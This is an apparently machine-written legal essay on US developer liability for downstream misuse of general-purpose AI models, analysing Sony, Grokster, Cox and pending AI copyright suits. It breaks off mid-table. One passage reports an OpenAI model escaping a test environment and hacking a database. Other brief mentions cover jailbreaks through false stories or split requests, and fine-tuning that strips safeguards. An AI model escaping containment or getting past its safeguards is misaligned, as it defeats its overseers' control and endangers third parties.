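# When Developers of General-Purpose AI Models Should Be Liable for Misuse by Others

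## The question and the legal terms it uses

General-purpose AI models write software, answer medical questions, draft contracts and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some people use them to commit crimes. The victim of such a crime has a clear claim against the criminal, but the criminal may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. It is much less clear whether the victim has a claim against the developer, meaning the company or group that trained the model and released it or offers access to it. In the United States, that question falls mostly under tort law, the part of civil law that lets people recover money for wrongs others have done them.

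People disagree about how far that claim should reach. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. Kraus (2026) notes in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that developers may face such claims under long-standing legal rules even without special state laws. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should arise from specific applications, not base models. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls a blanket rule of no liability indefensible, but grants that it is unclear how much liability a developer should have even under ordinary negligence principles. The possible rules include protection for products with substantial lawful uses, liability for encouraging or knowingly assisting a wrong,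 negligence, product liability, and an immunity like the one American gun makers have.

### What makes a model general-purpose

An older kind of AI model does one job. A model trained on driving data may steer a car, but it will not diagnose a disease. Developers of general-purpose models start by hiding parts of an enormous quantity of text, images or sound and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the missing parts well. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, regard this as the distinctive step. The developer trains the model only to fill gaps, but what it learns in the process is useful for many other tasks.

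The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act adds that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though some models that meet these criteria don't qualify and some that don't meet them do.

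A model's generality matters to liability because it makes harms harder to foresee. In most of tort law, a defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The maker of a tool for screening job applicants knows how it will be used and often works with the customer. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its final uses. But leading developers have publicly promised to test their models for certain kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, so they can hardly call those kinds unforeseeable, even if they could not have predicted the attacker or the target.

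### Who stands between the developer and the victim

When someone misuses a chatbot on the developer's own website, the user is the only party between the developer and the victim. Often a deployer or fine-tuner is also involved. A deployer is a business that builds a model into its own product or service, such as a shop whose customer-service assistant runs on another company's model. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change its skills or behaviour. One company may do both, and several deployers may work in sequence.

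The developer alone controls training. It can filter dangerous material out of the data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and test what the model can do before release. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the results of such tests do not reliably predict risk in real use. Ramakrishnan adds that people may discover the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities only after release.

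When releasing a model, the developer decides how much control to keep. If it hosts the model, the weights stay on computers it controls, and users reach the model through a website or a software connection (API). The developer can also admit people in stages. The US developer Anthropic gave one powerful 2026 model to selected parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly. OpenAI lets users verify their identity to gain access for high-risk cybersecurity work. A developer permanently gives up this control if it publishes open weights, which are files that anyone can download, run and alter.

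Hosting also lets the developer scan requests automatically, have staff review suspicious accounts, look for attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, and cut users off. The developer cannot see what users do with an answer after copying it elsewhere, or whether users, who know their own purpose, have stated it truthfully. A deployer may know more about its own customers and their trade, and it can write standing instructions for the model, but it usually has no direct access to the weights. A fine-tuner can remove safeguards even when the developer permits fine-tuning only through its own API, although the developer then has some chance of noticing.

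Different parties therefore have the knowledge and the control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes developers as knowing their models' limitations and typical failures but not how people will use them. That description is fair at release, but less so six months later if the developer hosts the model and reads its own monitoring reports.

EU law uses some of these words differently. Under the AI Act, a "provider" develops a system and markets it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses the system under their own authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies those definitions and classes an individual's private misuse, such as a revenge deepfake, as personal use. In the European Commission's reading, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the extra training uses more than a third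 of the computing power used to train the original. Public authorities enforce these regulatory duties, which are separate from the question of whether an injured person can recover money.

### Misuse, malfunction and the person harmed

Downstream misuse is harm that a user or other third party deliberately does with a model. In a malfunction, the model itself goes wrong, for example by inventing a drug dose or taking an action that nobody requested. Misuse and malfunction can cause similar damage, as two incidents cited by Ramakrishnan show. In February 2026 the press reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's model Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. Only the first incident was misuse, because a person used the model to commit the theft.

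Misuse and malfunction can overlap. A user who "jailbreaks" a model, getting past its safeguards with a false story or a carefully built prompt, is misusing it, but a safeguard has also failed. Some of the pending lawsuits over violent crimes combine the two, alleging that a chatbot fed the delusions of a user who then killed someone. The distinction still matters for proving carelessness. Ramakrishnan would let the victim of a plain malfunction reach a jury with no evidence of carelessness beyond the model's behaviour. There is much less reason to infer carelessness when a model wrote sound code for a user with a plausible story.

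Who gets hurt also matters. Misuse mostly harms strangers, but many of the early US suits against chatbot developers concern harm to users themselves, including suicides. Part of product liability law depends on what consumers expect, and a user, unlike a stranger, has chosen the product and may have read its warnings.

### One attack, four versions

Suppose a user with little technical skill wants to break into a hospital's computers. He uses a model to help him find a flaw in the hospital's software and write code to exploit it. The attack shuts down the hospital's records system, which delays treatment, and a patient suffers a lasting injury as a result. The hospital pays to restore its systems and loses income in the meantime. Assume that he could not have managed the attack alone and that the hospital's security was reasonable.

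The story is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Ramakrishnan uses a milder example, in which a model teaches a novice to code so well that he empties a crypto wallet. The hospital example adds bodily injury. Four versions of the attack differ in what the developer knew, did and could control.

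| Case | How the user gets the model | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hosted, with ordinary safeguards | The user conceals his purpose, and nothing alerts the developer |
| B | Hosted, with ordinary safeguards | The developer's own monitoring has flagged the user's aim, and service continues |
| C | Hosted | The developer advertises the model to people who want to break into systems |
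| D | Open weights, after a third party has removed the safeguards | The developer can neither see the use nor stop it |

In case A, the user might claim to be testing his own network, or split the job into small requests that each look harmless, a method that still sometimes defeats safeguards. Case B leaves open whether an employee ever read the flag.

### Routes to liability, and who must prove what

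Lawyers divide torts into intentional wrongs, negligence, and strict liability, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Tort Law* explains. The person who attacked the hospital committed an intentional wrong. To hold the developer liable, his victims must show either that it is responsible for his wrong or that it is answerable for its own conduct or product.

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. Its most familiar form is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for what an employee does as part of the job. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that vicarious liability does not normally extend to independent contractors. A customer who hides his plans is even less like an employee than a contractor is. Two other forms fit misuse better. Inducement means taking active steps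 to encourage others to use a product unlawfully. Aiding and abetting means knowingly and substantially helping another person commit a wrong. For either, the patient would have to prove that the attacker committed a wrong and that the developer encouraged it or knowingly helped.

Negligence concerns the developer's own conduct, even though someone else struck the blow. It is a failure to take reasonable care towards a person to whom the defendant owes care, with harm as the result. *Torts notes*, a set of course notes, divides the claim into five elements, and the plaintiff must prove them all:

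- Duty: the law requires this kind of defendant to take care in this kind of case.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the required standard.
- Factual cause: the breach contributed to the harm.
- Scope of liability: the harm is one for which this defendant should answer in the circumstances.
- Damages: the plaintiff suffered a loss that tort law compensates.

Strict liability removes breach from that list. The defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was, though the plaintiff must still prove causation and loss. US courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities and to parts of product liability.

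Under product liability law, every business in the supply chain can be liable for a defective product. In US law, the defect may be in how the maker built the particular item, in the design, or in the warnings. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff usually has to point to a safer design that was feasible at reasonable cost, and Gabison and Xian observe that this inquiry can come close to negligence. Product liability applies only to products, but software has features of both a product and a service, and when Ramakrishnan wrote, no state's courts had clearly settled how to classify it. According to *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a court that treats AI as a service asks whether the service met a reasonable standard of care, often one set by a profession such as medicine or law.

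In a civil case, to "prove" something generally means to show that it is more likely than not. The patient must show that the attack delayed treatment, that the delay caused or worsened the injury, and that the model's help made a difference to the attack. The best evidence on the last point may be the user's conversations with the model. In cases A, B and C the developer may hold these conversations, and the patient can demand them if the suit survives an early motion to dismiss, but in case D the developer has none. Gathering proof costs money, and Ramakrishnan warns that this burden can shrink settlements or deter an injured person from suing.

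The hospital's claim needs to be considered separately from the patient's because the hospital's loss is purely financial. Negligence law recognises a duty to guard others against such loss only in narrow circumstances. That restriction does not apply to the patient's bodily injury, so a rule may compensate the patient but not the hospital.

### What a workable rule has to do

A workable rule must be predictable, so that developers, deployers and insurers can tell before a release roughly which conduct will cost them money. Gabison and Xian argue that AI companies resist risks they cannot quantify, and that the parties can divide those risks by contract only once legislators and courts have made clear who bears them by default.

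Judges and juries must also be able to apply the rule to evidence the parties can actually get. Wang and colleagues note that once someone has fine-tuned a model or built it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts. A rule that depends on each party's exact contribution will therefore produce long and expensive cases.

The liability rule should cover the worst harms, such as those from biological or chemical weapons, because they matter more than harms like petty fraud. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

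A liability rule should reward safeguards, so that a developer that spends money on refusals, filters and monitoring is better off than one that does not. Liability can easily have the opposite effect. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of suits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. In case B, for example, a developer with no monitoring would have had no flag for the patient's lawyer to find.

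Finally, the rule should not discourage lawful use. The code used to break into the hospital could also have helped its staff find and fix the flaw. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever a user uses the answer for self-harm has good reason to make the model refuse far more often than is desirable, and most of the people refused would have meant no harm.

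## The rule that protects products with substantial lawful uses

Under American law, if a product has substantial lawful uses, a court may not presume that the seller intends the unlawful ones merely because it sold the product knowing that some buyers would misuse it. This rule began in patent law, and courts have since developed it mainly in copyright cases. General-purpose models have many lawful uses, so their developers have good reason to want courts to extend the rule to them.

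### From patents to video recorders

A patent gives its holder control over who may make, use or sell an invention. A competitor can undermine that control by selling the invention's essential parts to people who will build it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes how Congress dealt with such sellers in 1952. Under section 271(c) of the patent statute, someone who sells a material part of a patented invention is liable if they know it to be "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. The section exempts any "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". The maker of an ordinary steel spring is therefore not liable under this section, even if a customer fits the spring into an infringing machine. Anyone who actively induces infringement is separately liable under section 271(b).

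The exemption stops a patent from covering more than the invention. A patent holder that could block the sale of springs would control the market for something it had not invented, which would harm everyone else who needed springs. The U.S. Supreme Court used the same reasoning to bring the exemption into copyright law in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because its owners were recording the studios' programmes from television. The studios wanted damages and profits from Sony, and an order to stop it making and marketing the machine, but asked for nothing from the owners. The United States had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and manufacturers had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. According to Ochoa, the justices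 first voted 5–4 for the studios. Justice O'Connor then had second thoughts, the Court heard the case again, and in January 1984 Sony won 5–4.

The result depended on how people used the machine. Surveys of several hundred owners in 1978 showed that most of them used it mainly for time-shifting, which means recording a programme to watch once later and then erasing it. Many had also built up libraries of tapes. Some copyright holders did not object to home recording, including the major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers, who testified in favour of it. The Court held that time-shifting was lawful even without permission because it was fair use, copyright law's exception for certain unlicensed copying.

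Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, concluded that copying equipment "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Ochoa points out that Stevens worded the test differently in each of three consecutive sentences. In the other two, Stevens asked whether people widely used the product for legitimate purposes and whether its lawful uses were commercially significant. A product can meet one version and fail another. New software, for instance, may be capable of many lawful uses before many people use it or anyone makes money from it.

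The studios relied mainly on *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers*, a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. The film's producer had advertised it and sold it to distributors, who arranged public showings, and the Court held the producer liable. Stevens distinguished Sony's position because the producer had supplied the infringing work itself, whereas Sony sold a machine that could record anything on television. Sony's only contact with Betamax owners was at the sale, and it knew only in a general way that some of them might copy unlawfully. The Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling the machine with that general knowledge.

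### How much lawful use is enough

The Court set no minimum share of lawful use in *Sony* in 1984. It returned to the rule in 2005, in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*, a case about software that let people exchange music and other files directly between their computers. A lower court had protected the software's distributors, Grokster and StreamCast, because the software had lawful uses. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had encouraged infringement. It explained that *Sony* only stops courts from presuming intent from a product's design or distribution, and does not require them to ignore other evidence of intent. The Court did not decide whether Grokster's software had enough lawful use to pass the *Sony* test, but six of the nine justices discussed the point in two opinions.

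The main figures before the U.S. Supreme Court in 2005 came from an expert for the film and music companies, who estimated that 75% of the files available on Grokster were infringing and another 15% probably were. That left about 10% that seemed lawful. Justice Breyer, joined by two other justices, thought this was enough because the equivalent figure for the Betamax had been about 9%. That 9% was the share of home recording that involved religious, educational and sports programmes whose owners had testified that they did not object. Sports programmes alone accounted for 7.3% of home recording. Justice Ginsburg, also joined by two justices, thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak for the distributors to win without a trial.

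Breyer's comparison of the two numbers is less convincing than it looks, because the 9% included only recordings that the copyright holders had permitted. The Court in *Sony* had also held unauthorised time-shifting lawful, and that was most owners' main use of the machine, so the true share of lawful use was much higher than 9%. Neither opinion won a majority, so a developer whose product is used lawfully one time in ten still cannot be sure of protection. This uncertainty hardly matters for a general-purpose model, because lawful use is so common, but it matters a good deal for a narrow product such as a voice-cloning service popular with fraudsters.

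### *Cox* and the limits of knowledge

In March 2026 the rule became much more protective. This time Sony's music business was one of the copyright owners suing, and the defendant was Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for the copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying internet addresses it had traced to illegal file-sharing.

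Cox warned subscribers after a second notice and suspended their service after further ones. After 13 notices, it could terminate their service. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement during the period, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified, but a jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion, or a little under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

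The jury had found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement. Contributory infringement means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. Vicarious infringement, in copyright law, requires control over the infringer and a direct financial benefit from the infringement, but no employment relationship. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whatever they did online. It upheld the contributory claim, reasoning that supplying a product to someone known to be using it to infringe was enough, and ordered a new decision on damages.

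The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service was "tailored to" infringement. A service counts as tailored if it has no potential for lawful use on a substantial or commercially important scale. Internet access has that potential, and Cox had discouraged infringement. Thomas quoted a remark from *Kalem* that "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge on the part of the seller" is not enough.

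The copyright owners also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 statute that gives internet providers a safe harbour from liability if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. They argued that Congress would hardly have offered that protection unless providers that kept serving repeat infringers were otherwise liable. Thomas replied that the statute creates defences, not liability. The statute also provides that a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against its other defences.

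*Sony* had ruled out one inference but did not limit other theories of liability. For more than 50 years, lower courts had also allowed claims against defendants who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Under *Cox*, a copyright owner who cannot show that the defendant encouraged infringement must show that the service fails the lawful-use test. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but would have preserved claims for aiding and abetting. Ochoa criticises the majority for taking its two categories of liability from the patent statute without explaining why copyright should have no others, though he grants that lower courts should find the rule relatively easy to apply.

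### Products, services and ChatGPT

Ochoa mainly objects that the majority treated a service like a product. Sony sold a recorder, had no further involvement with the buyer, and could not know which buyers would infringe. A service provider deals with its customers continuously and may learn that a specific customer is breaking the law and intends to continue. The issue is then whether the provider must stop serving that customer.

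The best reply is that a continuing relationship matters only if it lets the provider identify who is misusing the service and stop only that misuse. Cox knew which account a notice concerned, but not who in the house, coffee shop or student dormitory had shared the file. It could not block only the infringement. Its strongest remedy was to cut off everyone on the connection, which Ochoa himself considers a disproportionate penalty. Continuing to serve these accounts is therefore weak evidence that Cox wanted anyone to infringe.

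That reply is much less persuasive for a hosted AI model. The developer's computers receive each request and produce each answer, so the developer can refuse one request and allow the next without closing the account. But Thomas wrote in general terms that knowledge and a failure to act are not enough for liability, and he did not limit this rule to providers as poorly informed as Cox. The facts of *Cox* therefore justify the result better than so broad a rule.

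A judge had already relied on the continuing relationship in a case about ChatGPT. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, the newspaper and other publishers alleged that ChatGPT users could obtain near-copies of their articles, and that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were liable for contributing to any infringement by those users. The defendants replied that their models had substantial lawful uses. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the claims.

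Stein gave three reasons. First, *Sony* and *Grokster* had reached the Supreme Court after the parties had gathered evidence, whereas he had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true. Second, he did not read either case as ruling out claims based on knowledge and material contribution. Third, he saw two factual differences from the Betamax. OpenAI and Microsoft had an "ongoing relationship" with users because their models responded to each prompt, and the publishers alleged that the defendants had built the models from copied works. That made the defendants look more like the film producer in *Kalem*, who had supplied the infringing work, than the seller of a blank recording machine.

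Eleven months later, *Cox* removed the theory of liability on which the claims rested, and the publishers dropped them. In August 2026, Stein dismissed the contributory claims of the Times and the Daily News with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that he also refused to let the two publishers add new contributory theories against Microsoft. Another publisher, Ziff Davis, may still sue again over a group of newer models, including GPT-5, because the court had put those claims on hold.

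Stein never had to decide whether ChatGPT passes the lawful-use test, but the publishers' retreat is good evidence of how experienced copyright lawyers read *Cox*. Zvi Rosen, a law professor who drafted a brief supporting the copyright owners in that case, had told MLex just after the ruling that contributory claims were weaker but still possible.

### Which product the court examines

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, a contributory claim against NVIDIA survived *Cox* because of how the plaintiffs, a group of authors, defined the product. NVIDIA supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit for building and training language models. The plaintiffs alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts (small programs) that downloaded a collection of training text called The Pile and prepared it for use. The Pile allegedly included about 196,640 books, including the plaintiffs' own.

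In a brief about *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) described the whole framework as general-purpose and argued that the authors had alleged neither inducement nor a service tailored to infringement. The authors' *Nazemian Supplemental brief re Cox Communications* (2026) focused instead on NVIDIA's "bespoke" scripts. On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar agreed that the analysis should focus on the scripts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he accepted for the time being that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and found that the authors had also adequately alleged inducement. He dismissed their vicarious claim, with permission to amend it, because they had shown only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books.

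The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) stresses that Tigar ruled only on what the authors had alleged, not on what they had proved. The evidence could still help NVIDIA. The books were only one part of The Pile, and NVIDIA says it trained one of its models on other parts. If customers could lawfully do the same, even the scripts might have a substantial lawful use. A final answer is some way off, because the hearing on whether the authors may sue on behalf of a class is due in August 2027, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports.

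The same choice between examining a whole product and examining part of it will decide most claims about general-purpose models. A complete model easily passes the lawful-use test, but a version fine-tuned for one kind of fraud may fail, as may a single feature, such as a built-in tool that only writes fake emails from the user's bank. If courts examined only the answer that a criminal used, the rule would protect almost nobody, because every victim would point to the answer that caused the harm. But a company could protect any criminal tool by packaging it with a general model if courts examined only complete platforms.

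Section 271(c) suggests a reasonable middle course, because it concerns components specially made or adapted for infringement. A court could examine anything that the defendant separately designed and supplied. That would include NVIDIA's scripts, since someone at the company allegedly wrote them for one dataset. It would exclude an answer that a model generates from a user's prompt, because nobody at the developer made a separate decision to supply it. What a court examines also depends largely on how plaintiffs frame their case. The Betamax had a pause button that let viewers leave out the commercials, but the studios challenged the whole recorder, so the Court had no reason to ask whether the button alone had enough lawful uses.

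Fine-tuned versions are harder to classify than scripts. A script is a separate file that can be read, whereas fine-tuning changes weights that also serve the model's other abilities. A model trained to stop refusing requests may still be able to draft contracts and debug code. It would then pass the lawful-use test even if the person who altered it did so to please criminals, though evidence of that motive could help prove inducement. A version trained only to write attack software looks more like NVIDIA's scripts, but security professionals need working attacks to test their clients' systems, and a court might count that as a substantial lawful use.

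### Outside copyright

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) groups AI platforms with the video recorder and internet access. On this reading, a developer is safe from contributory liability if its tool has substantial lawful uses and it does not market, design or steer the tool towards infringement. If courts applied this rule to other kinds of harm, developers and insurers could predict before a release whether the developer would be liable, and judges could often dismiss weak cases before the parties had spent much on evidence. The rule would also give developers no reason to make their models refuse harmless requests.

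The rule would also give developers little reason to add safeguards. A model with no filters has at least as many lawful uses as a carefully guarded one, so it passes the test just as easily. Cox's warnings and suspensions helped it show that it had not encouraged infringement, so visible precautions have some value in court. But a developer that says nothing about crime gets most of the same benefit without taking any precautions. *Cox* helps safety only by making monitoring less risky. If knowledge of misuse cannot by itself create liability, a developer can look for misuse without worrying that its own records will be the main evidence against it.

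The test also does not depend on how harmful the unlawful uses are. It turns only on whether lawful uses are substantial, so a million harmless conversations count in the developer's favour whether one other conversation produced a pirated song or a working pathogen. That may be tolerable in copyright, where an infringement usually costs the owner money, but it is much harder to defend if a rare misuse could kill many people.

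The reasons given in *Sony* apply poorly to bodily injury. The U.S. Supreme Court described copyright as a limited monopoly granted by Congress for the public's benefit, and it worried that the studios would gain control over a machine they had not invented. A patient who sues a developer over an injury has no monopoly and seeks only compensation, so winning would not let her decide who may buy the model. The Court also deferred to Congress because copyright exists only by statute, a point Thomas repeated in *Cox*. But state judges made much of personal injury law, and they have always had to decide for themselves how far it should extend. Finally, the studios failed to prove that time-shifting had harmed them or was likely to, whereas the patient in the hospital example has a lasting injury.

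The rule has limits even within intellectual property. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories*, a 1982 trademark case, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is responsible if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing a trademark. Ochoa observes that this is almost the standard the Court rejected in *Cox*, and he expects defendants to argue that *Cox* has changed trademark law as well. For now, a company that keeps supplying a known wrongdoer may be liable to a trademark owner but not to a copyright owner. It would be odd to assume that an injured patient's claim must follow the less generous copyright rule.

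Part of the rule carries over to AI models. Selling something with many lawful uses is poor evidence that the seller wants a crime to happen, whether the crime is piracy or an attack on a hospital. *Kalem*'s remark about indifferent sellers itself came from cases about selling alcohol to buyers who planned to use it unlawfully. The worry about public access carries over too, since damages large enough to drive a model off the market would also deprive lawful users of it. These are good reasons to apply the rule when a victim must prove that the developer intended the wrong. They don't justify applying it to claims that the developer was careless or that its product was defective, because neither claim requires intent.

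### The four hospital cases

In case A, where the attacker hides his purpose from a hosted model with ordinary safeguards, the rule rightly protects the developer. The model has many lawful uses, and nothing about its release suggests that the developer wanted anyone to attack a hospital. The court should not examine the attack code alone, even if the patient argues for it, because the developer did not separately design or supply that code, and even the code had a defensive use.

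The rule is hardest to defend in case B, where the developer's monitoring has flagged the user's aim and the service continues. If a court followed *Cox* closely, the flag would make no difference, because the developer knew of the danger and failed to act but did not encourage the attack. Yet this developer knew much more than Cox did. The flag concerned what a particular user was trying to do, and the developer could have refused his next request without disconnecting anyone else. *Nice Questions Unanswered* explains that the lower court in *Grokster* had read *Sony* more narrowly, and would have withdrawn protection from a distributor that had specific knowledge of an infringement while contributing to it and failed to act. With that exception, the patient in case B could bring a claim against the developer, but would still have to prove that the developer knew enough in time.

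The developer in case C advertises to people who want to break into systems. Its model may be as useful for lawful work as anyone else's, but the advertisements are separate evidence of its intent, and *Sony* does not require a court to ignore them. If the developer also built a tool for breaking into systems, the patient can ask the court to examine that tool separately from the model, as Tigar did with NVIDIA's scripts.

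Case D, with open weights, most resembles the Betamax because the developer has no control after release. That gives the developer a stronger claim to the rule's protection than one that hosts its model. The third party who removed the safeguards supplied a different product, so a court considering that person's liability would have to examine the altered version. If the altered model can still do ordinary work, it probably passes the test too. The patient would then need evidence that the third party had promoted it for attacks.

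## Liability for encouraging misuse

A company that encourages people to use its product unlawfully can be liable for what they do with it, even if the product has many lawful uses. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this rule, known as inducement, for copyright in *Grokster* (2005). Since *Cox*, a copyright owner will usually have to prove inducement to hold the developer of a general-purpose model liable for contributing to its users' infringement.

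### The companies that wanted Napster's users

Napster was an early music-sharing service that kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers. A court ordered it to block infringing songs, and it shut down because it could not comply. According to Ochoa, Grokster and StreamCast tried to avoid the same outcome by distributing software that needed no central index.

A Grokster user looking for a song sent a request to a "supernode", a computer on the network that kept a temporary list of the files other users were offering. If the song was on the list, the user's computer copied it directly from the computer that held it. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, worked similarly, but some versions had no supernodes and passed requests from one user's computer to another. Neither company ran a server that handled the searches or the files, so neither could tell who was copying what.

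Both companies knew in general terms that users were infringing copyrights, though. According to the Court's opinion, they conceded that most downloads were infringing, and the film and music companies had notified them of 8 million copyrighted files available through their software. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of that software.

Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a company is liable if it distributes a product in order to promote copyright infringement. Its purpose must be evident from "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement". The copyright owner must prove that the company had this purpose, that it distributed a product suitable for infringing, and that people who received the product actually infringed. Under this rule, a company is not liable merely because it knows that customers infringe, or because it gives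 them ordinary technical support or product updates.

### How the Court inferred intent

Souter singled out three features of the evidence, starting with the companies' pursuit of former Napster users. StreamCast gave away a Napster-compatible program that advertised Morpheus to the people who installed it. One executive wrote that the company would be ready to "capture the flood of their 32 million users" if Napster closed. The evidence against Grokster was thinner, but the company had put codes in its website so that people searching the web for "Napster" would find Grokster. Both companies also answered emails from users who wanted help with copyrighted films they had downloaded.

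Neither Grokster nor StreamCast tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of those it suspected of monitoring its network. Grokster emailed warnings to some users but never stopped anyone from sharing files.

The companies also earned more when people shared more files, because they gave the software away and sold advertising that appeared while people used it. Most of the file-sharing was infringing.

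Souter wrote in footnote 12 that a court cannot hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement, such as by not building filters, if its product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent. Otherwise the protection in *Sony* would mean very little. He also wrote that the advertising revenue would not have justified an inference of intent by itself. The pursuit of Napster's users was therefore the main evidence of intent, and the other evidence made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

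One of the most damaging pieces of evidence was an advertisement StreamCast had drafted, which asked where Napster's users went when "the lights went off". It was unclear whether the company ever released it, but Souter still considered it because even an unpublished advertisement can reveal its author's purpose.

### Disney's cases against MiniMax and Midjourney

Film studios are now using *Grokster* against companies whose models generate images and video. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese company MiniMax over Hailuo AI, a service that makes images and short videos from written prompts. The studios allege that MiniMax promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", advertised it on social media with generated pictures of their superheroes, and paid Instagram users to do the same (Loeb & Loeb, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, 2026). *AI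 Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniMax also sponsored tutorial videos on how to make scenes such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park.

Nanonoble, a Singapore company that the studios sued alongside MiniMax, relied on *Cox* when it asked the court to dismiss the case. It also complained that the studios' evidence of infringing output consisted mainly of 52 videos made by their own lawyers, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026). The objection is serious because inducement requires actual infringement by a user.

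On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. He found that the lawyers' samples plausibly showed that Hailuo readily produces infringing images, and that the studios had adequately alleged inducement through targeted advertising. To win at trial, the studios will probably need examples from real users.

The case against Midjourney, an American image generator, is less clear. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* explains that Warner's complaint relies partly on Midjourney's "Explore" page, a gallery of images and videos generated for subscribers. Warner alleges that the gallery includes its characters and encourages people to generate more of them, and that Midjourney used the characters in promotional material.

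In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim without a trial. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that after *Cox* the claim must fail because there is no evidence that the company displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In late August, Midjourney answered that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and on other people's conduct.

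The motion appears to be undecided. The latest reported order, from 29 September, concerns how Midjourney must hand over its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney's complaint about a lack of evidence should matter little at this stage, because the judge must accept the studios' factual allegations. If the studios have described specific promotional images that Midjourney itself chose, the reasoning in the MiniMax case favours letting the claim continue. A gallery that only displays subscribers' work is weaker evidence.

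Courts sometimes reject inducement claims early. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed music publishers' inducement claim against Meta but let them pursue Meta for its own copying. The film studios can also make a claim of direct copying, because they allege that MiniMax and Midjourney themselves make infringing copies. A patient injured by a cyberattack generally cannot argue that the developer itself carried out the attack, so she would depend much more on proving encouragement.

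### What would count against a model developer

These rulings concern copyright, but the same kinds of evidence could help show that a developer encouraged fraud or hacking.

| Evidence | Likely to count | Unlikely to count by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A promise to get buyers into other people's networks unnoticed | A promise to find weaknesses in the buyer's own network |
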